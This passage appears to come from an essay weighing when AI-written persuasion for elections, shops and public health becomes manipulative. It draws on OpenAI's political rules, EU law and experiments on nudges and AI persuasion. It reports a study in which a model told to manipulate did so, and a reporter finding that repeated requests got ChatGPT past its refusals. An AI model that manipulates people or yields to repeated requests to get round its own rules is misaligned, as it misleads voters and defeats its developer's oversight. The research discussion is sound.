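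The view is hard to apply to the ballot letters because voters disagree about whether the measure would make them better off, and the vote exists to settle that. An assistant that helped only the side it thought was good for people would be deciding the question for them. It can still consider how the letters affect their readers, whatever the result of the vote. A letter that leaves an old man on a safe street afraid to answer his door has harmed him even if it doesn't change his vote. The assistant would therefore refuse to aim the burglary letter at the most anxious people on the list. For the other letters, it would ask whether the organiser could tell each voter why she got hers, and rewrite any he would rather not explain.

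The health department has the best case of the three, because hesitant parents and the department both want the children to stay well. The assistant would write the leaflet, including the frightening description of measles, and might also suggest a nudge, such as a letter that reserves an appointment for each child and gives a number to call to change or cancel it. The department could explain that openly to any parent, but it could not openly defend telling parents that most local families vaccinate if only 45% do. Some children can't have the vaccine for medical reasons, and frightening their parents doesn't help, so the leaflet should tell those parents early to speak to their doctor.

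## The view that political targeting and mass production need their own limits

Suppose the ballot organiser accepts every correction an assistant suggests. His letters are accurate, signed and include the burglary figures, and he would happily tell any voter why she got her version. Some people would still want the assistant to decline, because the letters concern a vote and come in forty versions. They think honest campaign work can damage an election if it is finely targeted or mass-produced, even when no single voter has grounds for complaint.

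### The Model Spec on political targeting

OpenAI's Model Spec prohibits its models from providing advice or content designed to manipulate the political views of specific people or demographic groups. Neither users nor businesses that build on the models can switch this rule off. Its forbidden examples include an advert that plays on young Americans' fears about the Chinese Communist Party and a letter to convince 32-year-old Black men to support abortion bans. Persuasion aimed at a broad audience is acceptable, so a model may write a speech on why Candidate X is the best choice.

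OpenAI's examples include a user who wants a letter that plays on his neighbour John's insecurities to turn him against the mayor. The model should decline and offer a letter that isn't aimed at anyone in particular. It should also decline to write posts that stir up anti-government feeling among 18- to 25-year-olds in Britain by dwelling on their money worries. In a harder case, a 41-year-old father of two who plans to vote for Candidate X asks the model to change his mind. The model should give him information on the issues he mentioned and the general case for the other candidate. Refusing outright would break the rules, but so would giving him arguments fitted to him, because anyone could then get a targeted message by posing as the target.

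OpenAI seems to treat fitting a political message to a group as manipulation in itself, but it isn't clear about how small the group has to be. The letter to John would be manipulative by most definitions. But the request about 32-year-old Black men mentions no trick and no fear, and the resulting letter might contain only sound arguments. Another forbidden request is for ways to turn Indian voters, an audience of hundreds of millions, against their government.

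OpenAI calls this a cautious approach while its models become more persuasive, and is looking for ways to allow more political content. The rule was already in the February 2025 version, according to thezvi's commentary. OpenAI mentions no change to it in its notes on the December 2025 and August 2026 revisions, which deal largely with teenagers.

### OpenAI's campaign rules

A second set of rules limits volume. OpenAI's *Political Campaigning Restrictions* forbids anyone, from a single volunteer to a national party, to use its services to generate or distribute "scaled campaign messaging" for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure.

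| What a campaigner may ask for | What he may not ask for |
|---|---|
| A speech or script that a person will deliver | Campaign emails, texts, robocalls or social media posts |
| Slogans and themes that someone will deliver | Personalised adverts |
| Summaries of polls and surveys for his staff | Advice on which voter should get which message |
| Internal memos, budgets and event plans | A chatbot that talks to voters |

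OpenAI forbids messages written for separate groups of voters even if a person reviews each one before it goes out. Its objection therefore can't just be that a model makes mistakes, because a reviewer could catch those.

OpenAI doesn't give a number at which messaging becomes "scaled". A televised speech reaches far more people than forty letters, each sent to a hundred voters, yet the model is allowed to write the speech. The distinction makes more sense if it is about how a message is delivered, because a speaker is accountable for one text in front of people who can respond. OpenAI's emphasis on scale goes back some years. A post on its user forum, *Clarification regarding political/electoral use of GPT products*, quotes Kim Malfacini of the company's trust and safety team, who told the New York Times that campaigns could use the tools but that OpenAI wanted to stop "scaled use".

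### Letters that voters can't compare

When a candidate speaks at a town hall, opponents can reply, reporters can check what she said, and a voter can argue about it with a neighbour who heard the same words. If the organiser sends forty different letters, the other side may never see most of them. Hayek's point that persuaders compete with one another is less reassuring if they don't know which claims to answer. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/900 on the transparency and targeting of political advertising* (2024) includes among its reasons the concern that targeting fragments public debate.

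Targeting can keep causing problems after the vote. Suppose a measure raises $10 million a year and passes because older voters get a letter about police patrols, parents get one about teachers and drivers get one about roads, all of them true. When the council later has to cut one of the three, nobody can say which of them the voters approved, and each group thinks the campaign promised to fund the one in its letter. The organiser would have answered much of this complaint by publishing all forty letters in one place, because his opponents would have read them all even if few voters did.

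Mass production makes the problem worse, because the labour of writing used to limit how finely a campaign could divide people. If a volunteer needs ten minutes for a personal letter, letters to 40,000 voters take about 6,700 hours, or more than three years of full-time work. A campaign in a hurry would have needed dozens of writers, and any of them could have objected to a nasty letter or shown it to a newspaper. With an assistant, only the organiser has to be comfortable with what goes out. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) reports that some campaigns were already experimenting with AI texting before the US midterms, to hear from more voters and sometimes to persuade them.

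### One adviser for every side

A human consultant usually works for one side, but the same model may advise both candidates in every race in the country. Suppose there are 100 close races, and in each one the better consultant shifts the result by about one percentage point. If skill is spread at random between the parties, these shifts mostly cancel out, and the average over all the races is only about a tenth of a point. Now suppose one model writes for every candidate but argues slightly better for one party, and this also shifts each result by about a point. All 100 shifts then favor the same party, so the average stays at about a full point.

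This is a good reason to look for such a bias and remove it. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) describes a test of how its models respond to political topics, but a model could answer questions evenly and still write weaker letters for one side. Such a bias is a weaker reason to refuse campaign work altogether, because a model that wrote equally well for everyone would not have this problem.

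Even a fair model could leave both sides worse off. If both organisers send forty versions, neither gains on the other, and voters still can't compare what they have read. But neither side can safely stop alone. Katie Harbath, a former Meta executive, described this pressure to the Washington Post, saying that people on the left were asking why they shouldn't use AI if the right did (quoted in Slashdot's *How US Campaigns Are Already Using AI to Try to Sway Voters*, 2026). A company that serves both sides can stop both at once, which no consultant could do, but only if the campaigns can't go to another company.

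OpenAI gives a more modest reason for its ban. It says it wants to give the public, civil society and governments more time to adapt to AI, and is keeping the ban while people develop norms for using AI in politics. That can justify a temporary rule, but OpenAI sets no end date and doesn't say what would count as having adapted, so the ban could easily outlast the reason for it.

### The European Union's rules on political advertising

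EU lawmakers chose consent and disclosure over a ban. According to the European Commission, Regulation 2024/900 has applied in full since 10 October 2025. The legal scholar Max van Drunen describes its definition of political advertising as the first in EU law. The definition covers advertising by or for politicians and parties, unless it is purely private or commercial, and anyone else's advertising that is "liable and designed to influence" a vote or a law.

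The European Union sets three conditions for using personal data to target political adverts online. The advertiser must have collected the data from the person concerned. That person must have explicitly consented to the use of their data specifically for political advertising, so a general "accept all" isn't enough. And the advertiser may not profile people using sensitive data such as their health, religion or political opinions. Guessing someone's politics from the pages they visit counts as using sensitive data, even if the guess is wrong. The rules also forbid targeting with the data of anyone known to be at least a year below voting age.

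A party may still send newsletters to its members and subscribers, as long as it doesn't use their data to choose who gets which message. Anyone who targets adverts has to tell recipients which groups the campaign aimed at, what kinds of data it used and whether it used AI to target or deliver the advert.

The regulation's conditions on targeting apply online, so they would not cover the organiser's paper letters, though general data protection law would. The regulation's treatment of an assistant is less clear. It excludes printers and other suppliers who have no direct influence on an advert's content, but an assistant that drafts the advert has a great deal of influence.

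Google and Meta responded by ending political advertising in the EU, and Meta blamed the new rules. The encyclopedia article *Transparency and targeting of political advertising* records complaints that the definition is too broad, that small firms bear too much of the burden and that technical guidance came late. Agence Europe's *European Commission publishes guidelines before new regulation comes into force* dates the Commission's guidelines to 8 October 2025, two days before the rules began to apply.

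The platforms' withdrawal went well beyond what the law required. An advert shown to everyone needs nobody's consent, but campaigners can no longer buy even those on Google or Meta. This hurts new parties, which lose a way to reach strangers, more than established ones, which still have their mailing lists. A developer that found limits on targeting too troublesome to apply might likewise have its model refuse all political work.

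### Targeting as ordinary campaigning

Campaigners have always fitted the message to the audience. A candidate talks to farmers about milk prices and to students about rent, and nobody thinks she is undermining the election. Even the European Union accepts that targeting can help to inform citizens. Defenders of the limit can reply that a student may attend the farmers' meeting but can't read the farmers' mail. That is a fair objection to sending forty secret letters, but OpenAI's rule restricts more than that.

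Suppose a ballot measure would pay for ramps at every bus stop, and the organiser wants to tell wheelchair users what it would do for them. On a strict reading of a rule against addressing groups, the model should offer a letter for a broad audience instead. Most people in that audience can walk, so the letter will probably mention ramps briefly or leave them out. Such a rule hurts small groups the most, because messages for a broad audience usually focus on what matters to the majority.

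Parties and sitting politicians also have staff who can do by hand what the assistant declines to do. According to a Washington Post analysis quoted by Slashdot, the Republican National Committee was OpenAI's largest political customer and had paid it only about $9,700. The committee can afford to hire writers, but a first-time candidate with three volunteers may have no way to produce a decent email without the assistant.

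The rule also puts people who obey it at a disadvantage. The Post found 39 congressional candidates who had reported paying for OpenAI subscriptions, two of whom stated in their filings that they used them for advertising. In late July and early August 2026, its reporters asked ChatGPT for fundraising texts aimed at mothers, on behalf of a female veteran running for office, and got several. Some weeks later, ChatGPT refused the same request. It also wrote a fundraising email for a named candidate, then refused the same request later that day. When answers vary like this, a campaigner who keeps asking does better than one who accepts the first refusal. *OpenAI starts election 'war room' to monitor products during midterm races* (Parks, 2026) reports that by late October the company had set up a team to watch for uses that broke its terms.

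### Where politics begins

Eric Wilson, a Republican digital strategist, complained to the Post that a campaign may use ChatGPT to develop its policy on early-childhood education but not to write a social media post promoting it. OpenAI could defend that rule on the grounds that only the post goes to voters. The line between political and other subjects is harder to defend. The residents who want to save their playing field are fighting a planning decision, which isn't a candidate, a party or a ballot measure. But OpenAI also forbids lobbying, and the residents want to influence the council. If the council puts the question to a referendum, their leaflet becomes campaign material.

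Vaccination is hard to classify for similar reasons. OpenAI's *Ad policies* (2026) cover the adverts shown in ChatGPT, not what it will write. They bar adverts on contested social issues and all adverts from government bodies, including public service announcements, but let approved advertisers in the United States run disease awareness campaigns "without policy advocacy". A private hospital might therefore be able to run a measles warning in ChatGPT when the health department could not. A company selling adverts may reasonably want to avoid controversy, but an assistant that applied the same rules to requests would refuse to help the health department, whose job includes preventing measles.

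The EU regulation handles this better by looking at purpose. Messages from public authorities don't count as political advertising unless they are designed to influence a vote or a law. The rules therefore cover a leaflet that asks parents to support a bill on compulsory vaccination, but not one that asks them to vaccinate their children. Charities get less protection. Campaigners worry that the broad definition of political advertising will discourage them from speaking about abortion or domestic violence whenever a parliament is debating a law on either issue.

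### Anthropic's different choice

Anthropic dropped its own blanket ban on campaign content in 2025 but still prohibited voter targeting. Rijo reports that the targeting ban ended in November 2026. The organiser could therefore take a request to Claude after ChatGPT had refused it, which weakens the argument that a company can stop both sides at once.

The limit also matters more if targeted letters persuade people better than general ones. If they are barely more persuasive, OpenAI's rule gives voters little protection, but campaigners also lose little by following it. Either way, letters would still be hard to compare.

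### Applying the limits

The coat page isn't political, and every visitor sees the same one, so this view adds nothing to what the others require of the shop owner. Some of its defenders would want a limit if she asked for a different page for each visitor, based on what the shop knows about them. They would have to argue for that limit on other grounds, because shoppers don't have to reach a decision together.

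The assistant would decline to divide the organiser's voters by fear or to write a letter for each group. It could summarise a survey of what worries people in the district, without matching worries to names, and write him a speech covering burglary, class sizes and the cost of the measure. OpenAI's campaign rules would not let it do more, since even one letter to every household is scaled messaging. A more moderate version of the view would allow that letter, because everyone would get the same one. It might also allow a few versions, including one for wheelchair users about the ramps, if he published them all. That limit seems better, since it keeps the debate public and still lets the campaign address small groups.

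The assistant can help the health department with its leaflet, even though the leaflet is mass-produced and targeted at hesitant parents. Defenders of the view need to explain why this is acceptable when the ballot letters are not. Their best answer is that each parent decides for her own child, whereas voters decide for one another and need to have heard much the same case. This isn't entirely convincing, because an unvaccinated child can infect other people's children. If the district is also about to vote on whether schools may turn away unvaccinated pupils, the assistant should write only about measles and the vaccine, not the vote.

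## How much psychological techniques and AI change what people do

If fear, social proof and targeting hardly change what people do, an assistant that declines to use them protects the audience from very little, and the user loses little too. Whether the techniques work matters more to people who judge a campaign by its effect on the audience, or who want limits on political targeting because they fear its power, since their objections depend on it. It matters less to people who object to a false stock count, because they object whether or not it increases sales.

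Researchers have sharply lowered their estimates of how much nudges change behavior, but they have found in experiments that AI models can have large effects on people's opinions, at least right after a conversation.

### Nudges before and after correction

In 2022, Mertens and colleagues published the best-known average of nudge experiments. It drew on over 440 results from more than 200 studies, according to *The Effectiveness of Nudging and Its Ethical Implications*. The average effect was 0.43 standard deviations, where a standard deviation measures how much people typically differ from one another. If half of a firm's staff save more than $200 a month, an effect of that size would raise the share to about 67%.

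Because of publication bias, published studies aren't a fair sample of the studies people run. Suppose a nudge does nothing and 40 teams test it, each comparing 50 nudged people with 50 others. By chance, about one team in 40 will find that the nudged group did better by 0.4 standard deviations or more, which is enough to count as statistically significant. If that team publishes its result and the other 39 don't, readers will see a respectable effect from a nudge that does nothing.

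Chance affects the results of large studies less. With 5,000 people in each group, an effect of just 0.04 is statistically significant, and chance rarely produces one much bigger. So when the small studies in a field report much larger effects than the large ones, a likely reason is that studies that found no significant effect went unpublished.

In *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022) found a strong version of this pattern in the same data. Mertens and colleagues had also noticed the bias, but they called it moderate and did most of their analysis without correcting for it. Maier and colleagues combined several statistical models, giving the most weight to those that predicted the data best. Some models estimated how much more likely significant results were to be published, and others estimated how effects shrank as studies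 became more precise.

| Kind of nudge | Average effect before correction | After correction | After correction, using only each study's most precise result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information, such as telling people what others do | 0.25 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Structure, such as changing the default | 0.58 | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| Assistance, such as reminders | 0.22 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| All nudges | 0.43 | 0.04 | 0.11 |

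At 0.04, the share of staff who save more than $200 would rise from 50% to just under 52%.

The title of the paper is a little too strong, because the most precise results alone give weak evidence of an average effect, favouring some effect over none by about three to one. The effects also vary a great deal, so some nudges may work well even if the average one doesn't. Automatic pension enrolment belongs to the "structure" group, for which the corrected figures are inconclusive. In a separate reply, *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions*, Szaszi, Higney and colleagues (2022) argued that nobody should have expected nudges to work strongly everywhere.

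Stefano DellaVigna and Elizabeth Linos dealt with the problem of missing failures in another way. They compared nudges in academic journals with trials run by nudge units, teams that test nudges for governments and keep records of the trials that fail. *The Power and Peril of Precise vs. Round Health Message Interventions* reports that they found an average effect of 8.7 percentage points in the journals and 1.4 in the units' trials. That means 87 people in every 1,000 did something they otherwise wouldn't have done in the journal studies, compared with 14 in the units' trials. Publication bias may explain most of the gap. Changing what 14 people in 1,000 do is probably enough reason for a government to reword a letter it was sending anyway, but the effect is too small to call mind control.

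Social proof, which the shop owner and the health department both want to use, also seems to be weak. *Meta-analysis of randomised controlled trials testing behavioural interventions to promote household action* found that, in trials on climate change, comparing households with others had an effect of 0.077 standard deviations. That would move about three people in a hundred from below the median to above it. The estimate rests on some of the largest trials in the field, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Asking people to commit to a goal seemed to work better, but only people willing to commit took part, which inflates the result. In health, *A systematic review and meta-analysis of the effectiveness of social norms messaging* found too many positive results among the less precise studies, which is a warning sign of publication bias.

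*Emotion Beyond Bias* reports that telling people about a nudge doesn't make them less susceptible to it, but that it matters a good deal whether they already wanted the option it favours. If that holds generally, the health department could explain why its leaflet mentions other parents without making the leaflet less effective. The finding also makes nudges look less sinister, because they mostly help people do what they already meant to do. By contrast, the techniques that worked best on Luguri and Strahilevitz's subjects, such as hidden prices and obstacles to declining, made it hard for people to see or refuse what they were agreeing to.

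### Facts as the strongest lever on opinion

AI models have much larger effects on opinion than most nudges have on behaviour. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it with one of 19 models for about nine minutes and rated it again. The researchers told the model which side to argue and randomly assigned it one of eight strategies. Some strategies came from psychology, such as telling stories or appealing to the listener's moral values. Another was to focus on facts and evidence.

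The facts strategy was the most persuasive, moving people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a bare instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Appeals to moral values did worse than the bare instruction, as did deep canvassing, in which the persuader asks about the other person's experiences and listens sympathetically. On average, each extra checkable claim was associated with another 0.3 points of persuasion.

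Claims became less accurate as the models made more of them. One version of GPT-4o made accurate claims 62% of the time when told to use facts and 78% of the time otherwise. But the inaccuracy doesn't seem to have made the claims more persuasive. When Hackenburg and colleagues told a model to use made-up information, it made slightly more false claims and persuaded no better. Accuracy probably fell because a model told to produce 25 facts can't find 25 accurate ones. A campaigner can therefore check the claims and remove the false ones without expecting to lose much persuasive effect.

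A later study, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), compared AI models with skilled human persuaders. These included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the issues they would argue, spent about eight paid hours preparing and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The models still moved people 4.6 points further than the debaters did. Letting the debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them narrowed the gap but didn't close it.

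The debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words, while the models produced nearly 300 words in under a second. When the researchers held the models to roughly the debaters' speed and length, the number of checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and the models only tied with the coached debaters. The models' advantage seems to have come from how much they could say rather than from any special insight into individual or group psychology.

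The participants were bad at spotting false claims. The number of false claims a persuader made had almost no connection with whether participants thought the persuader had lied, and they felt they had learned as much from false claims as from true ones. This is a problem for the view that the user and the law should decide. That view relies on adults judging messages for themselves, and even those who can judge an argument can't check 37 claims in 15 minutes.

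Most of the effect also wore off. When Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed the same people five to ten months later, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. A campaign that reached voters in the last week before an election would benefit far more than one that reached them in spring.

These experiments concerned policies, whereas *Persuading voters using human-artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) studied candidates in the 2024 American presidential election and the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. The researchers randomly assigned people to talk to a model that supported one of the two leading candidates, and it shifted preferences by more than traditional video adverts usually do. They also tested persuasion on a Massachusetts ballot measure on psychedelic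 drugs, the nearest case to the organiser's. The conversations lasted three to five rounds, and about a third of the effect remained after more than a month.

Nature Asia (2025) also reports that evidence about policies persuaded people more than talk about a candidate's character. In all three countries, though, models arguing for the right-wing candidate made more inaccurate claims. A campaigner on that side would therefore get worse and less honest material unless somebody checked it. The participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, so the same conversations might not have the same effect during a real campaign.

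### Whether tailoring adds much

In earlier work, Matz and colleagues (2024) had ChatGPT write messages fitted to people's psychological profiles. According to the summary in *LLM-Generated Ads* (Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues, 2025), these messages did better than untailored ones across four studies. That would support OpenAI's worry about letters written for a particular group.

In the 2025 experiments on policies, Hackenburg and colleagues tried three ways of tailoring the model's replies to each participant. They gave the model the participant's opinion and reasons, trained it on conversations that included details such as age and party, or used those details to choose its replies. These methods added an average of 0.43 points, and none added more than one point. Telling the model to use facts added 2.29 points, about five times as much.

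Akbulut and colleagues suggest that the two teams disagree partly because they meant different things by tailoring. Matching a message to someone's personality is different from matching it to his age and how he votes. The setting may also matter. A model that knows nothing about a voter can still read what she types and answer her objection, so personal data may help less in a conversation than in a printed letter. However, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found in two American studies that neither tailored nor interactive messages were clearly more persuasive than a generic one.

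Tailoring can only help if groups respond differently to the same message, as *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* points out. Suppose the organiser has two equal groups of voters, older people and parents. The letter about police moves older people by four points and parents by three, and the letter about schools moves older people by three and parents by four. If he sends everyone the same letter, the average shift is 3.5 points. If he sends each group the letter that moves it more, the average is four, so targeting adds half a point. Researchers dispute how much groups differ, but most still think targeting works to some extent.

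If the larger experiments are right, a limit on targeting doesn't cover the stronger technique, which is filling a message with claims. OpenAI would have its model decline to write the parents' letter, but the same model may write a speech for a general audience with thirty claims in it. The best argument for the limit is then that voters can't compare what they were told, which holds even if the forty letters persuade no better than one.

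A voter who hears thirty true things about a ballot measure is better off if she can take them in, so an assistant shouldn't ration facts. But it should take more care over the facts it supplies than over the tone. If an organiser asks for a more convincing letter, the assistant will probably add claims, and neither he nor his readers can be relied on to notice the false ones. The assistant could give him the source for each claim and leave out any it can't support.

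### Getting people to act

Campaigns want people to act, as well as to change their opinions. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) measured whether people signed real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. To sign, participants had to go to a separate website and enter their name and email address. Those who talked to a persuasive model were 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign in the first experiment, and 19.7 points more likely in the second, than those who talked to a model about something neutral.

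The second experiment compared eight strategies. The one based on facts about the issue raised signing the least, by 16.2 points, though it was among the best at changing opinions. The strategy that raised signing the most, by 23.7 points, let the model combine everything, including emotional appeals, warnings of later regret and small commitments that led up to bigger ones. Across the experiments, the versions that changed opinions most weren't the ones that got the most signatures.

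The persuasive conversations changed opinions mainly among people who had not supported the petition, but they got signatures mainly from people who already had. An organiser trying to win over opponents therefore has reason to use evidence, while one trying to get supporters to return a pledge card may do better with a mix of evidence and emotion. Both will still do well without the more questionable techniques, since even at its worst the facts strategy got about two thirds as many extra signatures as the combined strategy.

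Facts may also change behaviour more when they explain what the action will achieve. In the last experiment comparing AI with experts, Hackenburg and colleagues gave people a £1 bonus and let them donate any part of it to Save the Children. A model that explained what a donation does raised gifts by about 21p compared with a neutral conversation, while professional fundraisers raised them by 7p. About four and a half months later, when the same people received another £1, neither conversation had a detectable effect on their donations. The sums are small, and nobody knows whether the model would still outperform fundraisers if the donation were £500.

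### Google DeepMind's study of manipulation

Akbulut and colleagues set out to separate fair persuasion from manipulation, which none of those experiments was designed to do. They ran nine studies of Google's Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. Each country had one study on public policy, one on finance and one on health.

Participants first gave an opinion. On policy, they rated a proposal such as letting police use live facial recognition. On finance, they divided an imaginary sum between a steady fund and a risky one. On health, they chose between two invented supplements, one stronger and one with fewer side effects. About a third then read a set of one-sided cards. The rest had at least five exchanges with a model with a hidden goal, such as getting them to choose the risky fund. The researchers told the model to use manipulative cues, such as appeals to guilt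 or fear, with half of this group. For the other half, they gave it only the goal and told it not to deceive anyone.

The model manipulated more often when it was told to. In the policy conversations, 30.3% of its answers contained at least one of the eight manipulative cues, compared with 8.8% when it was given only the goal and no instruction to manipulate.

The effect on people was much less clear. The table shows what share of the people who began on the other side, or preferred the other option, ended on the side the cards or the model argued for.

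| Subject | After reading cards | After talking to a model with only a goal | After talking to a model told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Finance | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Health | 46% | 41% | 55% |

On policy and finance, talking to a model changed more minds than reading the cards, but telling the model to manipulate people made no significant difference. That instruction did make a significant difference on health, and it also helped when the model was reinforcing a choice people had already made between the two funds. With the instruction, about 49% of people moved at least half of the money they had put in the other fund into the one they already preferred, compared with 42% when the model had only its goal.

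Some participants acted on their new opinions. About 40% agreed to sign a policy petition after talking to either version of the model, compared with 34% of those who had read cards. In the finance studies, people were more likely to stake a real bonus on their chosen funds. In the health studies, talking to a model did not significantly change whether people would pay for a trial of the supplement.

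Akbulut and colleagues conclude that a developer can't predict how much influence a model will have by counting cues. That seems right, but the cues may still do harm. People changed their minds more often when the model attacked an out-group or cast doubt on sources such as the news, but not when it appealed to fear or guilt. These are correlations, and the model may have appealed to fear mostly when someone was already resisting. If attacks on an out-group do persuade people, an assistant has a practical reason to be stricter about them than about appeals to guilt.

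The results also depended on the country. Participants in India differed significantly from those in Britain or America in 22 of 24 comparisons. The large experiments by Hackenburg and his colleagues used British participants, so their figures may not hold for a campaign in India.

A second language model counted the cues, so the two percentages are only as reliable as its judgments. It easily passed a test on clear examples, each labelled by two to five outside experts. For a harder test, the researchers took up to 100 answers per cue that an earlier version of the model had flagged and had two people label each one. Of the answers the model flagged in this test, about 70% contained the cue, according to the labellers.

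The people may have been wrong, however. In a small sample, experts agreed slightly more with the judge (0.15) than with ordinary labellers (about −0.05), on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Both figures are so low that they mainly show how little people agree on what counts as a borderline appeal to guilt. The difference between 30.3% and 8.8% is therefore more trustworthy than either number, because the same judge made the same sorts of mistakes on both sets of conversations. The researchers counted cues only in policy conversations because they had tested the judge only on those.

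### From conversation to page

Most of this evidence concerns people talking to a model, which can respond to their objections. The shop owner wants a web page, the organiser wants letters and the health department wants a leaflet, none of which can do that.

In the 2025 policy experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues had some participants read a 200-word message by a model instead of talking to it. Conversation was 41% more persuasive than the message with one model, a gap of about three points, and 52% more persuasive with another, a gap of about three and a half. The message alone therefore moved people by roughly seven points. *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* (Bai, Voelkel and colleagues, 2025) likewise found in three experiments with 4,829 people that reading AI-written messages shifted views on subjects as divisive as an assault weapons ban.

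So print keeps perhaps two thirds of the effect if people read it, as the survey participants had agreed to do. If one voter in ten reads the organiser's letter and it moves each reader by seven points, the average shift across the district is 0.7 points. If he builds a chatbot that moves each user by ten points but only one voter in a hundred talks to it, the average shift is 0.1 points, so the letter affects the vote more. That might no longer hold if campaigns reached people inside an app where they already chat every day.

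The evidence is less clear on whether AI makes published material more persuasive than a human writer would. *Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?* cites a review of 121 experiments, which predate today's models and involved nearly 54,000 people. The review found no overall difference between AI and human communicators in their effect on attitudes or behaviour. In one-way communication, such as newscasts, however, AI changed behaviour more than people did, the opposite of what recent work on conversation would suggest.

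The evidence on advertising is newer but weaker. Meguellati and colleagues asked 800 people to choose between adverts by AI and by human professionals. Both used the same techniques, including authority, scarcity and consensus (also called social proof). People preferred the AI's version 59.1% of the time, and its lead was largest for authority and consensus. In an earlier test of adverts tailored to personality, 400 people chose the AI's version 51.1% of the time, roughly level with the humans' 48.9%. Both tests measured which advert people preferred, not whether they bought anything. Because the AI and human adverts in the 800-person test used the same techniques, it also doesn't show whether "everyone in your town is buying" would sell more of the shop owner's coats than simply stating the price.

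An argument can seem persuasive without changing anyone's mind. *I understand your perspective* (Dönmez and Falenska, 2025) compared AI-written arguments with Reddit comments that had changed the original poster's mind. Crowdworkers judged the AI's argument more likely to change the poster's view in 83% of cases, but nobody had tested the AI's arguments on the posters themselves.

The cards in the DeepMind study are its closest match to the coat page, and they did surprisingly well on health. The health cards carried made-up reviews by supposed members of a focus group, whereas the policy cards summarised arguments and the finance cards gave analysts' opinions. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that the reviews may have appealed to people more. Every group saw something, so the study can't show how many people would have switched anyway, and supplements differ from policies in other ways. The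 result is still a reason to take invented customers seriously, even though true statements about what others do have such small effects. A seller can put any claim they need in a fake review, while a true statement is limited to a modest fact, such as that 62% of neighbours recycle.

An assistant that judged its letters and leaflets by the results of the conversation experiments would overrate their effect. It would also underrate a request to build something that can hold a conversation. If the organiser asks for a chatbot to call undecided voters and argue until they agree, the evidence that it could change their minds is much stronger than the evidence for anything he could mail, and the voters will have no way to check most of what it tells them before they hang up.

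## Whether a good cause permits stronger techniques

A health department could ask for a similar chatbot to call parents who have put off the measles vaccine. Many people who would refuse to build one for the ballot organiser would build this one, and some would let it press parents harder than they would let a shop press its customers. Get-out-the-vote groups often get the same leeway because most people approve of voting.

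### Judging causes and judging dangers

People who would allow stronger techniques for good causes point out that a technique is more acceptable when it benefits the audience. A line that makes a parent feel guilty may keep her child out of hospital, whereas in a coat advertisement it would only sell a coat. Other drivers let an ambulance go through a red light for much the same reason.

Nearly every campaigner believes in his cause. The ballot organiser may think that more police patrols will save lives, and a man who sells herbal measles cures may sincerely believe they work. An assistant that gave stronger tools to the causes it ranked highest would be taking sides among its users and rewarding those who lied about whom they worked for. The ambulance is also a poor precedent. Its siren warns everyone, and its driver may run a red light because lawmakers decided beforehand which vehicles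 qualify, not because her errand feels important to her.

An assistant can avoid some of this by judging dangers instead of causes. If fear is fair when it fits the facts and is relevant to the choice, a health department may use more of it than the coat shop, because measles is more dangerous than a thin coat. A company that sells carbon monoxide alarms may use fear on the same terms. The assistant still has to know the evidence on vaccines, but whether a vaccine works is a question that evidence can settle, unlike how much a city should spend on police.

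That leaves techniques that add no information, such as shaming people, and techniques that add false information. The case for allowing them in a good cause depends partly on how much more they achieve than a plain message would.

### Reminders to get vaccinated

Vaccination campaigns have some of the best evidence on this. *Megastudy shows that reminders boost vaccination but adding free rides does not* (Milkman, Ellis and colleagues, 2024) describes a trial with 3.66 million customers of CVS, an American pharmacy chain, who had already had their first course of COVID vaccine. In November 2022, CVS sent most of them one of eight sets of texts encouraging them to get a booster. Of those who got no text, 5.09% had the booster at CVS within 30 days. The texts raised that by 1.05 percentage points on average, or about one more booster for every 95 people texted.

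The wording made little difference. A plain text, which said that a booster was recommended and waiting, added 1.00 points. A warning about infection in the person's county added 1.11. The best text, which suggested a day, time and branch based on the person's last visit, added 1.20 and was the only one that clearly beat the plain text. The worst added 0.95. Offering a free ride to the pharmacy had no further effect. Milkman and colleagues asked 163 behavioural scientists to predict the results. The typical forecast for each text was two to seven times too high, so a campaigner who feels sure that a stronger message would work is probably too confident.

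A flu campaign may gain little from a small exaggeration, such as telling patients that a vaccine is "reserved" for them when the clinic hasn't set one aside. *A megastudy of text-based nudges encouraging patients to get vaccinated* (2021) reports a trial of 19 texts with 47,306 patients, in which texts with the "reserved" wording tended to do better. But Buttenheim, Milkman and colleagues (2022), in *Effects of Ownership Text Message Wording and Reminders*, found no significant difference between that wording and a statement that flu vaccines were available.

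The nearest test of the department's line about other parents comes from a Pennsylvania health system. *Effects of side-effect risk framing strategies on COVID-19 vaccine intentions* reports that emails emphasising social norms raised vaccination appointments there by around 3.5 points. Emails that reframed the risks of COVID did about as well, so receiving any message may have mattered more than the norm.

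Much of this evidence concerns people who were willing to act but hadn't yet done so. A reminder may have no effect on a parent who distrusts the measles vaccine, because she hasn't forgotten her appointment. Health departments that want stronger techniques usually want them for parents like her.

### How much fear helps

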